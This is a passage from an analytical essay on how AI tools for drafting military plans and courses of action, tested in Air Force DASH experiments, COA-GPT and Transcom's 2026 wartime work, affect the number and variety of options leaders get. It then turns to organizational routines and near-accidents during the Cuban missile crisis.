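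*Media Monitor* also reports that AI agents can build a simulation in hours that used to take specialists weeks to code. This could matter more than the 36 percent, because wargaming is often the first step that hurried staffs skip, according to Scale AI. Breaking Defense (2026) reported time savings of up to 90 percent in Air Force tests of AI-written courses of action (see the next section).

Two other accounts make some saving in mission analysis more plausible. Small Wars Journal describes an experiment at the US Army's Command and General Staff College that compared a traditional staff with one using AI and found that AI improved efficiency and written products. In an exercise described by the Modern War Institute, an AI tool gave the operations officer a working draft instead of a folder of notes, but people still had to check the essential tasks and judge the assumptions and risks.

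Checking may take longer than expected. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale AI, gave 20 language models ten invented crises, each with ten to twelve planning documents, and asked for a mission analysis. Another model graded the results against 1,257 requirements written by experts, and it agreed with human planners about as well as the planners agreed with one another. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62 percent of the requirements. Across the models tested under the standard conditions, the success rate was 58 percent when a document stated the answer outright and 33 percent when the model had to infer it.

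About six in ten failures were omissions. In one brief, Claude Opus 5 wrote "willing regional partners" where the documents named seven governments. The phrase is not false, so a tired officer could easily approve it, but it omits which governments someone has to ask for help. The models were also weak at identifying the decisions a commander would face later. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues estimate that a human team needs a week or more for one brief. They did not test human staffs, which may also miss a lot, so the 62 percent does not mean that the models did worse than officers.

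Fast automated drafting also predates language models. In experiments from around 2002, a program called CADET produced tables showing which unit should do what and when. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) reports that one such table took a team of officers about 16 person-hours without CADET and 0.4 with it, including 20 minutes of human editing. That is a fortyfold reduction in labor on a small plan, yet companies were still complaining about two-year plans in 2026. Drafting tables probably never took up most of those two years, though the armed forces may also have been slow to adopt such tools.

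### Transportation and Strategic Command in 2026

The war with Iran gave Transcom an urgent reason to use AI. The United States began Operation Epic Fury on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by holding up shipping near the Strait of Hormuz and attacking US bases. Transcom put data scientists next to the officers in its operations center and asked for a first working version of each tool within 24 hours. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they built about 33 apps in two weeks. One app summarized the previous day's movements and delays in about 15 seconds, a job that had taken four or five people hours to do. Another searched State Department cables for news about bases and permission to fly over other countries.

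These figures come from Transcom's own chief data and AI officer. They suggest that AI has made it much easier to know where everything is, which any replanning requires. DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026) reports that the command also rerouted aircraft through other airfields and ports during the war. General Randall Reed, its commander, said that information technology had helped to develop options faster.

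Strategic Command, which controls US nuclear forces, gets transport options from Transcom. In DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI*, Reed says that AI lets his Transcom staff provide these options earlier, so that Strategic Command can develop its own sooner. Admiral Richard Correll, who heads Strategic Command, says that a human will stay involved in nuclear decisions. Despite the headline, most of their examples concern routes, weather and supplies rather than complete war plans.

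The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes The Washington Post's claim that AI had turned weeks of battle planning into "real-time operations". The Post's evidence was a system that suggested and ranked targets. Choosing the next target for aircraft already within range is much easier than planning how to move an army to another continent.

### What cheap drafting leaves expensive

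The model above treats *c* as one number, but AI reduces only some of its parts. Suppose drafting accounts for half of the 15 units. Cutting drafting to a tenth lowers the total to 8.25, and three plans are worth making instead of five. The split varies. A developer at the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator, a military research program, estimated that teams defending computer networks spend about 75 percent of their planning time on analysis, reports and briefings. With that share, the total would fall to about 4.9, and a fourth plan would just be worth making. An army that needs ships and ammunition probably saves less.

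Stocks and transport are the clearest case. Transcom could change routes in 2026 because other airfields were open to it and it had stored fuel in several places. Reed told DefenseScoop that Transcom had been preparing its global network for a year and a half, and that Indo-Pacific Command supplied fuel for the war. Fuel sent to the Middle East is unavailable for a war in the Pacific, even if plans for that war rely on it. DefenseScoop also reported that senators at a hearing warned that the Iran war was straining Transcom's aging aircraft.

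Faster planning can use up supplies faster. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that an Army corps using AI needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. It warns that artillery working at this speed will soon run out of ammunition unless the Army also speeds up resupply.

The burden of rehearsal is hard to reduce because it takes up the troops' own time. A command with five plans and one large exercise a year can practice each plan about once every five years. Simulations can train the headquarters more often, but a port crew that has never unloaded a tank will not learn how from a simulation of the campaign. A staff with fifty plans would have to choose a few to rehearse, and leaders ought to know which ones.

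Allies also have to agree to their part in a plan. AI can search cables for a new limit on overflights and propose another route within minutes, but the government along that route still has to agree. Asking early makes the plan harder to keep secret and may provoke a public argument, but waiting risks a late refusal like Turkey's vote in 2003. A computer could quickly write a second plan for every ally that might refuse. That would have helped in 2003, though the ships would still have needed another port with room for them.

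Leaders' attention may be the scarcest resource. A defense secretary can reasonably spend an hour being briefed on each of five plans, but a hundred such briefings would take more than two working weeks. Leaders will mostly see summaries, and may order an option whose first irreversible act they have never discussed, as Bethmann nearly did with Liège. Staff officers could shorten the list, but then they would again be deciding which options leaders see.

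AI planning tools also create a new dependence. Indo-Pacific Command had built Anthropic's Claude into work throughout its headquarters when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense One's *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it’s working to adjust* (2026) describes how the command then hurried to make its systems work with any model. If a staff has stopped practicing planning by hand, losing its AI tool during a crisis could raise *c* again. In DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026), Reed says he hopes AI will make supply routes harder for an enemy to predict, but warns that an enemy could manipulate the algorithms and mislead the planners.

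Making plans easier to write would not persuade officers to prepare an option they do not want leaders to use. Van Evera suspected the Russian General Staff of withholding a plan for this reason. In the model, *g* is negative for such officers because they think the plan would do harm, so no value of *c* makes it worth writing. Faster drafting would at least stop them from claiming they had no time. A minister could also ask his own office to draft the missing plan with AI, but the office would need the army's data on reservists, trains and stocks. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that access to data, more than software, is the main obstacle even inside the US military, where individual units keep much of it in their own spreadsheets and slides. With AI, Sazonov could have had a partial mobilization plan drafted overnight in 1914 and still not have known that the regiments at Warsaw were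 waiting for men from Kazan.

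## Courses of action written by AI, and whether they differ from one another

AI tools can now write courses of action (COAs) much faster than staff officers can. But if Sazonov had received ten AI-written plans overnight and all ten mobilized the Warsaw district, he would still have had only one option. How much this speed adds to a leader's options depends on how many of the plans would work, how much they differ, and how many of them anyone seriously considers.

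### How staffs develop and compare options

After mission analysis, planners draft several COAs. According to the U.S. Army's *Developing multiple sustainment courses of action in support of a maneuver plan*, they do this by combining elements such as basing and tempo in different ways, so that the commander can choose one plan or merge several. Training material from Marine Corps University lists five tests that each COA must pass:

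- *Suitable*: it accomplishes the mission and fits the commander's intent.
- *Feasible*: the available time, space and resources are enough.
- *Acceptable*: the likely gain is worth the cost and risk.
- *Distinguishable*: it differs significantly from the other COAs.
- *Complete*: it covers all the tasks.

An officer can apply four of these tests to a single plan, but has to see all the plans to judge whether one is distinguishable. Plans that pass go on to wargaming and comparison, where the commander adds his own criteria, such as speed, a limit on casualties or political considerations.

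A staff that already has a favorite course of action can easily pass the test of distinguishability on paper by adding two poor alternatives that no commander would choose.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. For DASH-2, software teams had two weeks to build AI tools, and the Air Force then compared the tools with people working without AI. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that staff made three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools made ten in roughly eight seconds, or about 400 times as many per minute.

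Some of the AI plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude said the errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right sensor in certain weather. An officer would need to know the sensors well to notice.

The tools also had a narrower task than "battle plans" suggests. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that they had to choose the best available weapon for a target someone had already identified. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. A tool could reach that number by combining six aircraft, five weapons and ten launch times, and all 300 would still be strikes on the same target. Henley, who writes for the Air Force, also says the software was about as accurate as people, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised its share of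 valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

In September 2025, DASH-3 set broader problems, such as protecting a disabled navy ship or moving aircraft away from a damaged base. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 percent of the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of those written by people. The tools took less than a minute, while people took around 19 minutes.

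Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organizers had deliberately put the participants under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, but under pressure people forgot details that were still available to the software. They also had to use unclassified approximations of their usual data. The company behind the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and rewritten the narrative documents so that its software could read them.

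The comparison is also between the best of several tools and the ordinary performance of people, and the best human team may have done much better than 48 percent. The simulation only partly included weather, the source of Claude's example of an error in DASH-2, and organizers added its effects by hand. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that writing COAs is one of 13 steps toward an executable plan.

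Even with these caveats, DASH-3 is good evidence that software can produce workable options quickly when people are overloaded. It is much weaker evidence about variety, because the published results give the number and validity of the options but not how much they differ. Ohlund described the sort of difference that matters, explaining that a bomber can approach a target from several directions, each with its own risks and needs for refueling, jamming and reconnaissance. The Air Force has continued the series, and Henley (2026) reported on another two-week experiment in September.

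### COA-GPT

Goecks and Waytowich (2024) built COA-GPT, the US Army's best-documented tool of this kind, around OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. An officer gives it the mission, the terrain and a list of friendly and enemy units. The prompt also contains short extracts from Army doctrine. Within seconds the model returns a named plan with a brief explanation and one command for every friendly unit. The officer can ask for changes in ordinary language before approving the plan.

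Goecks and Waytowich tested the tool in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. A task force had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. The researchers generated five plans with each version of the tool and ran each plan ten times. A plan gained 10 points for every friendly unit that crossed a bridge and every enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for every friendly unit destroyed or driven back across.

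The best version of COA-GPT scored 3.4 percent below a human expert, who had the advantage of controlling the units throughout the battle, whereas COA-GPT gave each unit one command at the start. COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the expert or earlier AI systems did, probably because it could not react. The scoring partly hid this weakness, because a unit that crossed a bridge, destroyed one enemy unit and was then destroyed still earned 10 points. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, an article on COA-GPT and similar systems, Gallitelli (2025) warns against relying too much on such numbers and recalls the Pentagon's use of enemy body counts to measure progress in Vietnam.

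The experiment was not set up to produce variety. COA-GPT's standing instructions required each COA to differ significantly from the others, but the researchers requested only one COA at a time, so the model had no other COA to contrast it with.

Human feedback may have reduced variety further. Goecks and Waytowich gave every plan the same two corrections, one about the helicopters and one about dividing the force. The average score rose and the scores varied less. Because the game involved little chance, they attribute the variation in scores mainly to differences among the plans. The corrections therefore probably made the plans more alike as well as better, and a commander's preferences might do the same in a real headquarters.

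GPT-4 Turbo is far behind current models. The U.S. Army War College's *Can AI Pass the US Army War College* reports that faculty panels gave its final oral examination to several commercial models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and no examiner failed any of them. This suggests that COA-GPT would argue for its plans much better if it ran on a newer model, though an oral examination on strategy does not test whether a model can position tanks well.

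In July 2026 the Army took COA-GPT to Project Convergence Capstone 6, its largest experiment, at Fort Irwin in California. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes COA-GPT as a testbed in which researchers can swap one AI component for another and soldiers can show what they want by drawing on a shared map. The laboratory published this account during the exercise and gave no results.

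### Counting different options

A simple measure separates the number of options from their variety. Sort the options into distinct types, and let *s* be the share of options in each type. The effective number of options is then

1 / Σs²

Σs² is the chance that two options picked at random, with the first put back before the second pick, are of the same type. If all the options are of one type, that chance and the effective number are both 1.

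| Set of options | Types | Σs² | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 options, all different | 3 | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| 10 options, split 4, 3, 3 | 3 | 0.34 | 2.9 |
| 10 options, split 8, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| 100 options, split 98, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.96 | 1.04 |

Three different plans from a human staff can therefore offer more variety than ten from a machine. But variety is of little use if the plans fail. At the rates in DASH-3, three human options would include 1.4 workable ones on average, while ten from the best tool would include 9.7. If the machine's plans had the 8–1–1 split, their effective number would still be about 1.5. On these invented but plausible figures, the human staff and the machine would offer roughly the same number of distinct, workable plans.

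Nearly identical plans also tend to fail together. Using several teams on the Polaris missile was a safeguard only because the teams worked independently. Ten versions of a plan that all depend on the same bridge lack that protection, because destroying the bridge would ruin all ten.

Whether AI-written plans count as different depends on who defines the types of plan. For a battalion commander, crossing by the northern or the southern bridge may be a real choice. A president deciding whether to attack at all would count both as the same option. Similarly, ten routes through Belgium would have been one option for a Kaiser who wanted to fight only Russia. Someone other than the tool's developer should therefore define the types before seeing the plans, based on the decision the leader has to make.

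The effective number can also understate the variety in a set of plans. In the table's last row, the set of 100 plans contains the same three types as the first set, and a reader who looked through all 100 would find them. Reporting both the number of types and the effective number is useful because a large gap between them means that alternatives exist but are easy to miss.

### Do language models keep giving the same answer?

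The best-known evidence that AI models give similar answers comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots. They used software to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists, with 1 as the highest possible similarity. For a single model, the average similarity among answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of them compared it to a river.

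Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures exaggerate the problem. The original study used pairs of answers to unrelated requests as its baseline, and any two answers to the same request will look similar by comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent scored above 0.8. People also often compare time to a river, but nobody had collected human answers for comparison.

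Some similarity remained after this correction. Pairs in the original study passed the 0.8 mark two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. In a new test with 15 models from three companies, 80.5 percent of the answers about "time" used the river, although "time" was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested. The other answers used dozens of different images, from a pickpocket to a glacier. This closely resembles the 8–1–1 split, but the rare answers were more varied.

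Metaphors are very different from military plans, which have to fit a particular map and enemy. Models are also not always so uniform, as they gave inconsistent answers to repeated questions about escalation. But an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues is closer to war in one respect, because the players had a reason to differ. According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), which summarizes the experiment, language models in coordination games stayed as similar as before even when the rules rewarded them for diverging, whereas human players learned to differ. An enemy could easily predict a planner that behaved this way, especially if the enemy had access to the same model.

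### Monoculture in command

If the courses of action an AI model writes for a headquarters are similar, the commander has fewer distinct options. If many headquarters use the same model, they may also make the same mistake at the same time. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a group of decision-makers can be worse off if they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is better than any alternative they have, because their errors then coincide.

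Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) apply the idea of "algorithmic monoculture" to military command in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*. They argue that shared AI systems will reduce the differences in thinking that help armies recognize deception and surprise. For example, if five headquarters rely on the same model, and it mistakes a certain kind of dummy tank for a real one, an enemy who discovers this can fool all five. If five differently trained intelligence officers made the judgement instead, it is more likely that at least one would object.

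Raghavan has since become less worried about monoculture in general. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that the common objections to monoculture either fail or are not decisive. Their main examples are civilian decisions such as hiring and lending, where the case for a single good algorithm is stronger than in war because no opponent is trying to destroy the organization that uses it. Armies had a kind of monoculture long before AI, since officers attend the same staff colleges and learn the same doctrine. Whether AI makes this worse depends partly on how many models an army uses and how differently it instructs them.

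### Ways to widen the set

The easiest remedy is to change the instructions. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request, such as telling the model to avoid clichés or to choose something other than the obvious answer. All five made the answers more varied by most of the study's numerical measures. Under the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48 percent to about 35. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could have been chance. (They used a different formula, which gives 1.9 instead of 1.5 for the 8–1–1 split.) Rewording the request clearly changed the wording of the answers and probably made the most common idea less dominant, but it may have added few new ideas.

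In their data, models asked for a metaphor about time gave a list of alternatives instead of one answer in 132 of 750 responses, and most of the rare images appeared only in those lists. Excluding the lists reduced the effective number of images from 6.2 to 1.9. The lists came mainly from five of the models, so this was not a controlled test. Still, a staff would probably get more variety by asking for ten different plans in one reply than by asking for one plan ten times, which is in effect what the COA-GPT experiment did.

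A staff could also choose the types of plan in advance. COA-GPT's extracts from doctrine list six forms of maneuver, including the frontal attack, the flank attack and infiltration. If the staff asked the AI for the best plan of each form, plus one that waits for the enemy, it would get seven different types of plan. Some of the plans would be bad, but the commander would see why.

Mixing models from different companies may help less than expected. The river still dominated when Schaeffer and colleagues pooled 15 models. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models with similar training may not provide real diversity.

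AI critic agents, which are told to find faults in another agent's plan, might at least remove near-copies, since comparing two plans is easier than inventing a third. It is less certain that they would notice what everyone has missed. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a War College exercise in July 2025 about a Chinese cyberattack. The students' policy proposals and the AI both left out Taiwan, and a human instructor noticed the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot, by design, suggest something nobody has mentioned, but one exercise with an older model is weak evidence for so general a claim. An army could test this by removing an important issue from a set of planning documents and seeing whether human or AI critics were more likely to ask about it.

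### How a long list becomes one option

Reading 300 solutions at ten seconds each would take 50 minutes, which is too long during a battle, so the software has to rank them. Ranking by score can leave little variety at the top of the list. Suppose the best plan scores 90, small variations on it score between 88 and 89.9, and the best plan of a different type scores 85. If there are at least nine of these variations, the top ten will all be versions of one idea. Showing only the highest-scoring plan of each type would avoid this.

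Srivatsan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Warfare*, sees priorities as the main problem. He argues that AI systems can readily generate unusual scenarios, but efficient staffs put them in annexes that decision-makers never read.

People may also stop looking for other options once they have seen the first suggestion. In another War College game in July 2025, a team of Army staff officers asked Donovan, an AI system from Scale AI, for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players discovered this half an hour into the game, and one still defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say the team nearly lost because of the delay, though they call their evidence anecdotal.

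Psychologists call this habit of deferring to a machine "automation bias". Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time, even when these were clearly wrong, but do not say how closely the tasks resembled military planning. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares West Point cadets with civilians of similar age and education in a target-identification task. It notes that there has been little behavioral research on the subject in military settings.

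Deferring to the software is sometimes the better choice. A tired officer in DASH-3 who simply accepted the best tool's plans would have done better than most of the people who wrote their own. Deferring is most dangerous when the ranking leaves out something the commander cares about, such as an ally's reaction, or when the situation differs from those in which the tool has performed well.

The formula for effective options can also measure how varied commanders' choices are. If they take the first plan on the list 80 percent of the time and the second and third 10 percent each, the effective number is again 1.5, however different the three plans are. Armies could test the effect of list order in exercises by giving teams the same plans in different orders. If teams choose whichever plan is listed first, the software that orders the list is in effect making the decision.

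Several remedies make people think before they see the ranking. Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to study a problem themselves before consulting the AI. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, recommends compulsory pauses for reflection in training exercises. Both take time, which staff in a headquarters under attack may feel they do not have.

A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division saved time by using AI for planning work other than developing courses of action (COAs). Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, told reporters that language models handled three-dimensional space too poorly to develop COAs, so his officers wrote their own during a large exercise in April 2026. According to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026), they used AI for mission analysis and for writing orders, and could issue a first warning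 order within half an hour of hearing from division. Bell said this left more time for wargaming, and that in one defensive battle his battalions had their orders 72 hours in advance. The battalions used the time to rehearse and build extra obstacles, and the defense held.

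## Military procedures under presidential supervision: the Cuban missile crisis

Bethmann and Sazonov learned too late what their armies were about to do. President Kennedy tried hard to avoid this during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. On 14 October an American U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy consulted a committee of advisers, the ExComm, and on the 22nd he announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. On the 28th Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, agreed to withdraw the missiles. During the crisis the White House followed individual Soviet ships on maps and could speak directly to destroyer captains.

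The Cuban missile crisis tests whether military routines cause trouble mainly when leaders are not watching, because the president was supervising them. Graham Allison thought routines caused a great deal of trouble even so, and the crisis was the main case for his organizational-process model. Later research has weakened most of his examples but has also found others that were more dangerous.

### Missile sites built to a standard pattern

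The Soviet armed forces hid the missiles well on the voyage to Cuba but set them up in the open. Each medium-range site had four launchers, like the sites in the Soviet Union, and the launchers for longer-range missiles stood 750 feet apart, the usual Soviet distance. American analysts had photographs of the Soviet sites and a Soviet manual from a spy, so the standard layout helped them recognize the sites in Cuba. The crews began serious camouflage only after Kennedy's speech. Allison argued that they had never camouflaged a site in the Soviet Union and did in Cuba what they knew how to do.

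General Anatoly Gribkov, who inspected the sites for Moscow, later gave a different reason for the missing camouflage, saying that nobody could hide fuel trucks, cables and concrete slabs from above among Cuba's sparse trees. But after 22 October the crews put up nets, painted the missile covers and worked more at night. Kennedy told the head of the CIA that without the early pictures they might have missed the missiles. The crews could evidently improvise camouflage within days, but they had orders to be ready by early November, and working at night or under plastic sheets in the heat would have slowed them down. The deadline therefore probably explains much of the lack of camouflage, though habit explains the layout well.

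Khrushchev had foreseen the spy planes and sent antiaircraft missiles to Cuba before the nuclear missiles, apparently to shoot the planes down. But the crews had orders to fire only in response to an attack, so they let a U-2 pass on 14 October, which was probably the opposite of what Khrushchev wanted. On 27 October, when he was looking for a way out of the crisis and probably did not want a plane shot down, a Soviet crew shot down another U-2 and killed the pilot. Historians generally think that Soviet officers in Cuba decided to fire without Moscow's approval.

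### The air strike

Kennedy was at first tempted to bomb the missiles. Some of his advisers wanted a "surgical" strike on the missiles alone, but the Air Force offered a much larger attack and would not promise to destroy more than 90 percent of the missiles. Allison argued that the planners had started from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba, and that the 90 percent limit was false. He also argued that a manual classifying the missiles as "mobile" led planners to think they had to bomb a wide area.

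Later records show that the Air Force had been revising its plan since August, when Kennedy asked for a study of possible attacks on Cuba, including a pinpoint strike. Pilots had practiced in Nevada on a model of a Cuban aircraft shelter. The planners added antiaircraft sites to the target list to protect their own pilots, and Soviet MiG-21 fighters because these could bomb Florida, where the air defenses were weak. By 21 October the recommended attack needed 350 to 500 sorties (flights by single aircraft), up from 194.

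The limit on certainty was real too. Planners aimed for a 90 percent chance of destroying a target, because going much higher took far more aircraft. The six medium-range sites had 24 launchers. If a strike has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, its chance of destroying all 24 is

0.9²⁴ ≈ 0.08

or about 8 percent. Even with a 99 percent chance for each launcher, the chance of destroying them all is only 79 percent. A single surviving missile could have destroyed an American city.

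Allison was right that the armed forces largely decided what "air strike" meant, but the option changed during the crisis. Low-flying planes brought back better photographs, and civilian experts found that moving a missile took days. On 25 October Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told Kennedy that a few aircraft now had a fair chance of destroying the missiles. A smaller strike had become an option within nine days because leaders kept asking about it and had time to wait for an answer.

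### Did the Navy disobey Kennedy?

On 23 October the British ambassador suggested stopping Soviet ships closer to Cuba, to give Khrushchev more time to think. Kennedy agreed, over objections from McNamara and probably the Navy. Allison suspected that the Navy had left its ships where they were. He inferred from the boarding of the freighter *Marucla* that one destroyer had been waiting 500 miles from eastern Cuba, which he took to be the Navy's original line. He also noted that a Soviet tanker had reached Havana, apparently without being stopped.

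Allison and the historian Philip Zelikow published a revised edition of *Essence of Decision* in 1999, which Bernstein reviewed critically in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Their new account of the quarantine undermines the old suspicion. McNamara had first proposed a line about 800 miles from Cuba, and Kennedy changed it to 500, so the destroyer was roughly where Kennedy wanted it. The tanker is also weak evidence, because the quarantine did not cover fuel. Khrushchev had also allowed tankers to continue to Cuba, according to the National Security Archive (2008), a research institute in Washington.

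Even the revised edition describes Soviet ships turning back just short of the line on 24 October, when Secretary of State Dean Rusk famously remarked that the two sides were eyeball to eyeball and the other fellow had just blinked. *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Dobbs, 2008) found that this confrontation never happened, because Khrushchev had turned his missile ships around more than a day earlier. *That was no eyeball to eyeball* (Dobbs, 2012) reports that the leading ship, the *Kimovsk*, was 750 miles from the line and heading home. A Navy captain's note cited by the National Security Archive puts the turn at 3 a.m. Washington time on 23 October, eight hours after Kennedy's speech. Moving the line therefore made no difference to the *Kimovsk*, and the ExComm spent the morning of 24 October fearing a collision between ships that were hundreds of miles apart.

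The Navy may have helped avoid a confrontation. On 21 October its chief, Admiral George Anderson, suggested a grace period so that Moscow could send new instructions to Soviet captains. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962* confirms that the quarantine proclamation was to include one.

Anderson is better known for his quarrel with McNamara on the evening of 24 October. McNamara went to the Navy's operations room to ask how it would stop the first ship. In the version Allison used, Anderson waved a book of regulations at him and told him to go back to his office and let the Navy run the blockade. Dino Brugioni, a CIA photo analyst, later reconstructed an argument about two destroyers far from the blockade line, which Anderson said were keeping a Soviet submarine submerged.

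There was clearly an argument, but Anderson did not refuse an order in either version. McNamara had urged Kennedy that morning not to restrict the commander on the scene. On the 26th a Swedish freighter ignored the Navy's signals to stop, and the White House decided against firing and the Navy let the ship go.

In a 1992 review of Allison's models, the political scientist David Welch found little evidence from the crisis that routines had fixed the leaders' options. Hoyt (2000) lists his review among several prominent critiques, along with Bendor and Hammond's. Welch's criticism fits the air strike and the quarantine well, because the president was asking questions about both and the armed forces adjusted. It applies less to activities that nobody at the White House was asking about.

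### Four events that leaders did not foresee

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan used declassified records and interviews to compare two theories. According to the first, organizations can run dangerous technology safely if they have enough training, discipline and backup systems. According to the second, "normal accidents" theory, some accidents are bound to happen in systems whose many parts affect one another quickly and unexpectedly. During the alert of October 1962, Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bomber and long-range missile forces, flew 2,088 B-52 missions without a crash, which gave some support to the first theory. But Sagan also found many close calls, and he concluded that the second theory explained the record better.

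Vandenberg Air Force Base in California normally tested long-range missiles, but during the alert its crews put nuclear warheads on most of them. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) quotes Sagan's finding that one Atlas missile was ready for a test when the alert began. Nobody stopped the test, and the crew launched the missile toward the Pacific on 26 October as scheduled. If the Soviets knew that the base now had armed missiles, they could have mistaken the launch for the first shot of a war. There was no known Soviet reaction.

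On 27 October Captain Charles Maultsby took off from Alaska in a U-2 to collect air samples near the North Pole that might contain traces of Soviet nuclear tests. He lost his way and spent about ninety minutes over the Soviet Union. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters took off to protect him. Because of the alert, the American planes carried nuclear air-to-air missiles (Cold War International History Project, 2024), and their pilots had physical control over firing them. Maultsby got back to Alaska without anyone firing. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that the Soviets could easily have mistaken the U-2 for a nuclear bomber.

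The third event took place at sea that night. Four Soviet submarines had sailed for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. To make them surface, the US Navy dropped practice depth charges too weak to damage them. McNamara had ordered this new procedure on 23 October. According to a National Security Archive chronology, the State Department had notice of it delivered to the Soviet government that evening, but the submarine captains appear never to have received it. The National Security Archive (2012) also describes extreme temperatures and equipment breakdowns on board, which made misjudgments more likely.

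According to the National Security Archive (2022), submarine B-59 surfaced because its batteries were exhausted. Captain Valentin Savitsky then climbed to the conning tower, where he met searchlights, planes 20 to 30 meters overhead and bursts of cannon fire. He thought war had begun, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. A signaling officer was blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signaling and calmed him down. Nobody passed the order to the torpedo officer. In the popular version, three officers voted on firing the torpedo while depth charges exploded around them, and Arkhipov voted no. Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* reported from a 2002 conference that his intervention had stopped an attack.

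The evidence for the torpedo order is indirect. Savitsky had died by 1997, when Arkhipov gave his only known public account, a talk published in English as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*. Arkhipov described Savitsky's shock but presented a dive and an attack only as things a captain might have done. The officers who say that Savitsky called for the torpedo were not on the tower. He very probably panicked, and he may well have given the order. If the later sequence is right, Kennedy had worried about the wrong procedure. He asked about the depth charges on 24 October, but Savitsky was frightened by the behavior of the planes and ships after he surfaced.

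The fourth event was a false alarm on the morning of 28 October, when radar operators reported a missile flying from Cuba toward Florida. Officers had no time to act, so they waited for an explosion, but none came. Someone had run a test tape of a simulated attack just as another radar picked up a satellite.

### Routines that nobody stopped and orders that people resisted

When Kennedy heard about Maultsby's flight, he said, "There's always some son of a bitch that doesn't get the word." But nobody had told the base in Alaska to stop its sampling flights. By the time McNamara grounded the U-2s, another one had already left on the same mission, and the base called it back. The Vandenberg test also went ahead because nobody had canceled it.

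Maultsby's flight is a better example of Allison's organizational model than the quarantine line was. The navigation error was chance, but Maultsby was near the Pole because his unit was keeping to its schedule, and the fighters had nuclear missiles because alert procedures called for them. Dobbs is therefore only partly right that Allison's models leave out unpredictable incidents like this one.

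A leader can also stop one dangerous routine and miss a similar one. The United States had 15 Jupiter nuclear missiles in Turkey. Kennedy feared that their crews might fire them if the Soviets attacked Turkey in response to an American attack on Cuba. On 21 October he ordered a special instruction telling the crews not to fire without his permission. At a meeting the next morning, he learned that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had objected and that nobody had sent it. He insisted, and it went out about an hour later. Nobody at the meeting mentioned the American fighter-bombers in Turkey, which posed the same danger. These aircraft went on alert that day with nuclear bombs on board, and their crews received no special instruction.

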